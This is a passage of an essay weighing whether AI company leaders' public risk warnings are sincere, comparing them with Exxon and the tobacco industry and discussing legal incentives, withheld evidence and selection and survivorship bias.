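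I don't think the first rule is sound, because Exxon and the cigarette makers had an obvious reason to sound calmer than they were. The second is more plausible, but applying it requires knowing which statements benefit the speaker. Warnings may attract investors, but they can also be used in court. Tobacco lawyers spent decades keeping admissions off paper because an admission could lose a lawsuit. If an AI model causes a disaster, the victims' lawyers will be able to cite Amodei's public warnings to show that he knew of the danger. That legal risk makes the warnings slightly better evidence that he is sincere.

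A company can also acknowledge a general danger while hiding specific evidence of it, as a tobacco executive would have done by saying "smoking may carry risks" while withholding the mouse studies. The closest case in the AI companies' record is Anthropic's omission of a set of examples from its public risk report. Anthropic did show those examples to METR, whereas the cigarette makers gave their critics no such access.

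Finally, these cases are a biased sample because they are famous. Suppose the public fears the products of 100 companies, and executives at 10 of them privately share that fear. Lawsuits and leaks might make 5 of those 10 notorious. Of the other 90, whose executives saw no danger, perhaps 2 would become well known. Executives would then have hidden their fears in 5 of the 7 famous cases, or 71 percent, but at only 10 percent of all the companies. People who reason about AI leaders from Exxon and tobacco companies alone will therefore expect too much concealment.

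The bias is the opposite for gambles with extinction. If a nuclear test had ignited the atmosphere, nobody would be left to study it, so every such gamble on record is one that humanity survived.
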